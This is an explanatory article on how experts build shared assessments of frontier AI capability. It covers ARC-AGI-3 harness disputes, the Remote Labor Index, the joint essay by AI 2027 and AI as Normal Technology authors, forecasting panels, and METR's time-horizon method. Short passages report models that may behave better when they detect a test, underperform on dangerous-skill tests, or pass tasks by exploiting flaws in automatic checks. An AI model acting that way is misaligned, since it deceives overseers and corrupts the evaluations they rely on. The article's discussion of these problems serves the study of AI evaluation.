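# Agreeing on what frontier AI can do today: how experts and governments build shared assessments

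## What would it mean to agree on what AI can do today?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the strongest public ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies. Researchers, officials and company leaders disagree about what AI will be able to do, and often about what it can do now. One person thinks the strongest models can already do much of a skilled professional's work, while another thinks they are good at tests but unreliable at most other things. These two will interpret any forecast differently because they disagree about what the models can do today.

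A shared baseline is a description of what AI systems can do at a stated date, which people with opposing views accept as a starting point. People can accept one without committing to a view on risk or regulation, but it helps with both. For example, a law that covers models above some level of ability is hard to apply while people dispute which models have reached that level. Experts and governments have tried to produce baselines through public test results, joint statements by opponents, international scientific reports and tests that several governments ran together.

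### Four disputes that sound like one

Arguments about what AI can do tend to mix four disputes: what score a model got, what the score shows about its ability, how far that ability translates into real use, and what comes next. The first three concern the present, and evidence available now could in principle narrow them.

All four came up within days of OpenAI releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. The Next Web, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, objected that the same model scored 62.7% when run through the test's own software. This dispute about the score was fairly easy to resolve, since the organisation behind the test had published both numbers on launch day.

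Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, did not dispute the result and called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he denied that it proved artificial general intelligence (AGI), said the key question was how robust the new ability is, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, also did not present the result as proof of AGI. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the result a major milestone but said the foundation was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

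A forecast can be wrong even when the measurements of what AI can do today are correct. Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected that AI would continue to need many more exploratory moves than people do, even in games it eventually solved. Astra, in its best conditions, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The prediction was wrong, but the low scores of earlier models were still correct. Readers can also accept measurements without accepting a forecast based on them. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) calculated that if the time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability) keeps doubling every six or seven months, models will handle week-long programming tasks in 2027. A reader can accept every measurement behind that calculation and reject the assumption that the doubling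 will continue.

### How one model earns different verdicts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to act, watch what changes, guess what counts as winning, and plan.

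The score compares the number of actions the model uses on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The average person scores lower than that, because they fail some levels and take unnecessary actions on others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A model that scored 60% on the same games would therefore fall well short of the human baseline but beat the average human tester, and two careful people could each choose one of those descriptions and think the other misleading.

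The **test setup** is the software, tools and limits within which a model runs during a test; engineers also call it a scaffold or harness. In July 2026 OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 software discarded its model's private reasoning after every move. The model kept a record of its moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest text instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng and colleagues' software has the model write each game's rules as a working program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this software and a second, higher-effort run at the games it had done badly on, the same trained model reached 95.35%.

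OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test what GPT-5.6 Sol could do in July. OpenAI holds that a test should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that one standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are sound, but for different purposes. OpenAI's suits a buyer who wants to know what the product does, and ARC Prize's suits somebody ranking models who wants them to run under the same conditions.

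**Elicitation** is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. In ARC Prize's tests on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The low-effort run cost more, at about $38,000 compared with $26,000. With software that preserved the model's reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. Someone who tries a model once on default settings and sees it fail may therefore wrongly conclude that it cannot do the task.

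**Contamination** is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer while appearing to work it out. Test makers usually guard against this by keeping the questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the earlier versions of the test, the foundation reports top scores only on hidden tasks. But testing a company's model requires sending even these tasks to the company's servers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, but it acknowledges that some may leak over time and therefore calls the set "semi-private".

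The ARC Prize Foundation considers the public ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the hidden ones, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. These scores alone do not settle whether the model had seen the public games before. One reader might take the higher public score as a hint that it had. Another could answer that both scores are low and that the foundation allows a gap of 15 points when it verifies outside submissions.

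**Saturation** is the point at which top models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer tells them apart. Lee traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and from 2024 every frontier model scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the top scores had almost no room left to rise. Anyone who tracked only MMLU would have wrongly concluded that AI progress had stopped.

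**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Marcus's objection concerns construct validity, and ARC Prize concedes part of it, acknowledging that the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Even when the tasks are the same, the scoring rule can change which model comes out ahead. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, lists two results on an office-work benchmark called AA-Briefcase. Scored against a rubric, Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2%. On an Elo-type rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785. Which model is better at office work depends on which score one thinks better reflects office work. A capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks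 into a single number for each model, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This matters little for a puzzle game, where the model either finds the exit or does not, but a good deal for tests of conduct, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with a customer. It could also score below its real ability on a test of dangerous skills. Two people can therefore see the same test find no bad behaviour and disagree about whether the model was behaving as it ordinarily does.

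Finally, the people arguing may not have the same model in mind. Company staff may be talking about an internal model, which the company uses or tests but has not released, and it may already do things that outsiders don't expect until next year. Access to released models can also differ. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public with safeguards that pass many questions on biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, and offers vetted security teams a sister model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's cybersecurity scores are for Mythos, which most Fable users cannot get. People may also get access at different times. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had an advance look at Astra and sceptics did not, which meant that for a while only the enthusiasts could check what it could do.

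### Two models, four figures

Results for two frontier models from November 2026 show how widely correct numbers can differ. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 is its main rival. Faisal (2026) reports both of Astra's results in *ARC Prize 2026*. The first reports in November gave Fable's score on the standard setup as 79%, while Faisal gave it as 81.2% in December, a difference too small to affect anything below.

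| Score | Model and benchmark | Conditions | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Software adapted to OpenAI's models, which carries reasoning from move to move | Every level finished at least as efficiently as the human baseline |
| 70.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard setup, with only the notes the model chooses to keep | The same |
| 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard setup | The same |
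| 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index | High reasoning effort | Every project judged at least as good as a professional's |

Astra's two scores differ by 30 points because its reasoning was preserved in only one of the tests. With that reasoning, it plays these games as efficiently as the people who finish them. When it has to rebuild its understanding from its own notes, it plays less efficiently or fails levels. "Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3" and "Astra trails Fable on ARC-AGI-3" are therefore both true, the first with reasoning preserved and the second on the standard setup. Anyone who quotes either claim without its conditions will seem to be wrong.

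Fable's two scores come from different kinds of test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. A near miss counts the same as an unusable file, whereas ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit for an inefficient win. Somebody also has to judge each freelance project, while the rules of a puzzle game determine whether the player has won. Fable's 79% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't be converted to the same scale as its 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and the gap between them does not measure how much ability is lost between puzzle games and paid work.

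The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real use than most benchmarks, so its recent movement drew attention. Anthropic's table lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks before Fable 5.2, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major release at length, thought the jump alone established that Fable 5.2 could handle previously impossible tasks. Yet in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) also told readers that for most purposes they would not find it appreciably better than Opus 5.5, which scored 21.3%. The two claims are consistent because most of what people ask of a model is easier than a freelance commission, and Opus 5.5 was already good enough for those requests.

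The 41.3% figure also doesn't mean that the model could take over 41.3% of freelance work, let alone of jobs. Lee points out that in real workplaces one task depends on another, goals change as people work, and colleagues may disagree about whether a task went well. A self-contained project that ends in a finished product leaves out most of this.

A fair baseline for early December 2026 might include two findings. The best public models can work out the rules of unfamiliar closed puzzle games and play them as efficiently as people who succeed at them, provided the models' software preserves their reasoning between moves. The best of these models also matches or beats a professional on about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The conditions belong in the baseline because they are part of the findings. The baseline avoids the words "general intelligence" and doesn't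 describe a trend. Marcus could accept it while keeping his doubts about robustness, as could OpenAI while still objecting to the standard setup.

### Judging a baseline

To decide how much to rely on a baseline, it helps to ask who produced it, who could check it, whether it recorded dissent, and how soon it went out of date.

Who produces a capability claim matters because most of these claims come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic published Fable's Remote Labor Index score on its own product page. The score could still be right, but a rival or a regulator would also want it from someone else. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, takes donations from AI companies. It discloses them and says that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over what it tests or publishes.

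Test results are hard to check when part of the test must stay secret. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and move-by-move replays, and three outside academics review its methods, though not each individual result. But its hidden games would stop working as a test if they were published, so outsiders can repeat the procedure only on the public games and must take the headline numbers partly on trust.

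ARC Prize has a mixed record on handling dissent. OpenAI published its complaint about the standard setup on 29 July. By early September the foundation was reporting two scores for GPT-6 Astra, each with its conditions, and had promised to continue. Readers can now see what the disagreement was about and how much the setup changes the score. However, the summary table on the foundation's site, ARC Prize's *Results*, omits this information. Its single ARC-AGI-3 column names no setup and shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September. On the standard setup they rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase and a fairer measure of how much the model itself had changed.

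Assessments of AI can go out of date within months. When ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.51%. By mid-November, the summary table had models from three companies above 97%. ARC Prize plans to launch a harder successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. On the Remote Labor Index, the best result was 2.5% in October 2025, and Fable scored 41.3% thirteen months later. Most of either rise could have happened while a committee spent a year agreeing on its text.

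## What do experts who disagree about AI's future agree on about its present?

Two groups of researchers set out opposite views of AI in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far exceed human ability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, members of both groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points they agree on.

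### How opponents came to write together

The essay grew out of a workshop that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they looked for disagreements about the near future that people on each side held strongly. To their surprise, they found none, even though people from the two sides had debated each other before. Kokotajlo had debated both Kapoor and Narayanan in public, and Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, had debated Kapoor.

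Carlini wrote the first draft, using conversations with the other five at the workshop and elsewhere. Those five then rewrote it several times until each was satisfied that it represented their views. Because every author could soften any sentence, much of the essay concerns what is "possible", what will "probably" happen, or what would not surprise anyone.

### What both sides accepted

The experts drew their main dividing line at "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can therefore do virtually everything people do. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until that point, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Before strong AGI, they expected AI to function mostly as a tool and to be unable to work autonomously for long periods. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, but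 not dramatically, because if one part of the research were automated, another part would hold it back.

Five of the eleven points are about AI's progress and importance. The other six, which are mostly about policy, include the clearest statements about existing systems. All six authors agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that evaluations often fail to detect misaligned behaviour. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

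They also agreed that high benchmark scores do not guarantee useful work, but differed on how large the gap between the two is. Narayanan and Kapoor held that existing benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they do not measure well what they are meant to measure. In their view, a model might fix the software bugs in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought the gap was smaller. They saw some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, including RE-Bench, which consists of day-long AI research tasks.

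This part of the dispute is about what AI can do now. People on opposite sides could look at the same RE-Bench score and disagree about how much of a researcher's job the model could do.

### How the joint expectations have fared

The authors thought AI might saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 by 2027 or 2028, and possibly even ARC-AGI-3, which had not yet opened. They added that a single system could do this without tuning for each task. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though not on the standard setup. Software that merely preserves a model's reasoning seems to meet the authors' condition, while software written for the benchmark's games would not. The forecast looks good so far, but it was a safe one because the authors had only called the outcome possible.

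Their prediction about science was much less accurate. They wrote that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". Ten months after they wrote this, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The expectation in the original statement has failed for mathematics, but these results do not settle it for experimental science. The best defence of the statement is that software can check a proof, as *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) explains, whereas a new drug or material needs slow physical experiments. Two other defences are weaker. The first is that people chose the problem, and *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on it. But a doctoral student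 whose supervisor suggests a problem still makes the discovery. The second is that people gained little understanding from the result, as mathematicians told Brumfiel in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). That affects how valuable the discovery was to them, but does not establish who made it.

The statement about autonomy is harder to score because the authors never said how long a "long period" is. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described models finishing very large software projects when checking the result was easy and took few resources. If the statement covers such projects, it is now wrong. The authors had anticipated part of this, since they expected AI to be reliable enough to be useful wherever a person can reasonably verify the work. But they seem to have underestimated how much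 of that work AI could do before a person needed to step in.

The expectation that people would still do most jobs has held up. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most forecasters had rightly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by then. None of the authors would be very surprised if, by the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. This expectation cannot be checked until then, and even then it will be almost impossible to refute because it only describes what would not surprise them.

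Before the essay appeared, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had pushed back their median forecasts for strong AGI. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Todd nevertheless ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Anthropic was ahead of the scenario's largest AI company, earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026 compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

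### When opponents are wrong together

A claim that both Narayanan and Kokotajlo accept probably doesn't depend on either camp's hopes or fears. But both camps can make the same mistake, and they seem to have made one about science. Both expected original discovery to come late in AI's development, close to the point at which AI can do nearly everything. Instead, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics while the best public model still fell short of a professional on more than half the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

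Many others made this mistake. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. The people who wrote the joint essay were drawing on much the same evidence as everyone else, so their agreement was less independent than their public quarrel made it look.

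The surprise didn't settle the older argument either. Kokotajlo's side can point to how fast AI advanced in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that most people still have the same jobs even though AI can now prove great theorems, which is roughly what they mean by a normal technology.

A joint text is better evidence of where two sides disagree than of what AI will do next. "Common Ground" showed that in 2025 the two camps disagreed little about the following three years. That was useful to know, and it remained true after some of their shared expectations failed. But anyone who relied on the essay to plan for no AI discoveries before 2029, because even the most alarmed experts expected none, would have been proved wrong in less than a year.

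### Forecasts that can be scored

The essay is hard to judge in large part because it doesn't define words such as "independently" and "long". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, tries to avoid such vagueness by asking for dated probabilities or numbers. One of its earlier projects was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work on a question together instead of answering each other in print. The institute chose 22 participants and asked them to look for cruxes, which are specific questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute.

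The institute also ran a tournament in 2022 to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another. It had 80 expert participants and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four AI outcomes, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did.

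In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Their track records therefore could not help settle the dispute over that risk.

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The institute began surveying the panel in the summer of 2025 and plans to continue roughly monthly for three years. At its public launch, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan is a co-author of its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Because the same people answer repeatedly, LEAP can show whether events change their minds, which a single survey or joint essay cannot.

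Two later reports from the Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), compare some of the panel's forecasts with results. Todd, a member of the panel, has scored others.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
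| Longest task that AI completes with 80% reliability, in human working time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
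| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, and AI had almost reached the fifth, on task length, with more than seven months left. The miss on programming is smaller than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out, the score came from only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. Todd thinks one forecast, a median of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026, might have been too high.

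The second row shows how a forecast can start from outdated information about the present. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest published result was 1.5 hours, and panellists in effect predicted that it would roughly double by December. Three days before the survey closed, METR, the nonprofit that measures these time horizons, published the new result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The model had to exist before METR could test it, so some of the progress that the panel expected over the next seven months had already happened.

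These surprises hardly moved the panel's long-term views. LEAP asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. They may have been right to treat faster benchmark progress as weak evidence about society in 2040. The small shift also suggests that better measurement of today's AI may not reduce the larger disagreement much.

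LEAP has had its own disputes over what its answers mean. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked panellists, in effect, to predict how their fellow panellists would later judge which had come closest. Readers objected that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers as probabilities that each scenario would happen. The institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

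In February 2026 another argument followed a survey about when AI would outperform superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone could check the wording it complained about. By July the institute judged that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test. De Neufville (2026) had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* thought it was close. By then de Neufville had been working with an AI forecasting company.

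### Agreement about something else

Some efforts to find common ground are about policy or the distant future, so we learn little from them about current models. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Someone who thinks current models are overrated could accept both, and so could someone who expects them to transform the world next year. The proposal is therefore useful for discussing strategy, but it doesn't help settle what AI can do now.

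In a survey published in July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. They split almost evenly on who would be able to develop frontier AI, with 46% expecting that ability to remain in a few hands and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens of states and other actors.

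CFR suggests that the split reflects different beliefs about whether progress will keep requiring ever more computing power. Part of that question can be studied now, by measuring how much computing power today's models need and how quickly models that use less catch up. The survey did not ask about this, so its answers don't show whether respondents agree about current models.

### Why more evidence may not be enough

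CSET published its own report on the July 2025 workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. Larsen and the other co-authors thank Carlini and Kapoor for their part in the discussions. *When AI Builds AI* covers the same meeting that produced "Common Ground" but gives much more space to what the participants could not settle.

The experts agreed that frontier companies were already using their best models to help build better ones, often before releasing them. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee was using internal AI tools to create about a thousand environments for training future models. It was less clear how much this sped up research overall, and Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

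Participants disagreed about how these gains would add up. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of the research and each improvement to speed up the next. Others reasoned from Amdahl's law, a principle from computing which implies that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once other parts become the bottleneck. For example, if coding is half of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. A third line of argument was that people would keep finding new kinds of work that further progress required and AI could not yet do.

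Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast AI progress and people who expected slow progress could each explain away evidence against their view. In mid-2025, frontier models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. The slow-progress camp saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast-progress camp saw poor software that somebody would soon fix. When AI automated more research tasks, the fast-progress camp saw the beginning of an acceleration. The slow-progress camp replied that these tasks were the easiest to define and check, so the next ones would be harder.

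The two camps' own writing follows the same pattern. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself and the resulting systems will make the other side's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground is hard to find and describe how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

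One way around this is to ask people in advance which results would change their minds. METR (2025) did so in a pilot study with experts and superforecasters, asking how likely it was that AI progress would speed up threefold. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the two groups gave median answers that were closer together, at 20.5% and 18%. A result that everyone expects can't do much to settle an argument, even if the test is a good one. Participants would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected that by 2027. *AI 2027* had singled out RE-Bench as one of the benchmarks that would provide important evidence.

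The workshop participants still wanted more measurements. They ranked AI research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting the direction of research. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two, where the camps disagree most about whether AI can replace people. Information from inside companies could help, such as the size of the tasks that staff hand over to AI, but companies released it voluntarily and inconsistently. This was still the case in July 2026, when, according to the policy think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter claiming, among other things, that full automation of AI research was close.

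The broad abilities participants wanted to track included whether AI can handle messy tasks with unclear goals, whether it can learn new skills as it works, and how long a task it can complete. Only the last had a well-established measure, METR's time horizon, and Toner and colleagues marked it as especially valuable and especially feasible to collect.

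## How does METR's time horizon work, and how far can it be trusted?

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. Most people have a better idea of what a programmer can get done in two hours than of how hard it is to score 60% on a particular benchmark.

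### From tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The collection behind its public chart for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A typical task is to write a particular function or to train a program that sorts data into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic check that marks the result pass or fail.

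METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

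Next, METR runs the model on every task six to eight times. Before these runs, staff adjust the test setup on a small separate set of tasks so that the model doesn't fail for trivial reasons. Afterwards, they look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check, and correct those scores. The process usually takes at least a week or two, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

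Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's passes and fails, giving less weight to tasks with many closely related tasks in the collection. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For example, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

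Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 48 minutes. Then (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 1/5, so β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.861. For a one-hour task, β(ln 4 − ln 1) is 1.194, and σ(1.194) gives a predicted success rate of about 77%. For an eight-hour task, β(ln 4 − ln 8) is −0.597, which gives about 36%. The curve declines slowly enough that the predicted success rate on a forty-hour task is still 12%.

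### What the number means

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, and a model could run all day and still fail at something that takes a person 20 minutes.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gave GPT-5 the same kind of two-hour job every day might therefore find that it always succeeds or always fails.

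METR times people who are new to each task, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the project would often be quicker. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

A manager also can't tell from the horizon which jobs are safe to hand over to a model. In a January 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors pointed out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than it has in its whole collection.

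### How models outran the tasks

In the original 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Frontier models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

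In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Much of that drop came from the change in tasks, since the two estimates used mostly the same models. On the new collection, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

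*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

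The estimates for individual models became less precise over time. METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each estimate by randomly resampling the tasks and runs many times and recalculating the horizon each time. The first five rows below date from January 2026. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra wrote in March, soon after she joined METR.

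| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
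| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

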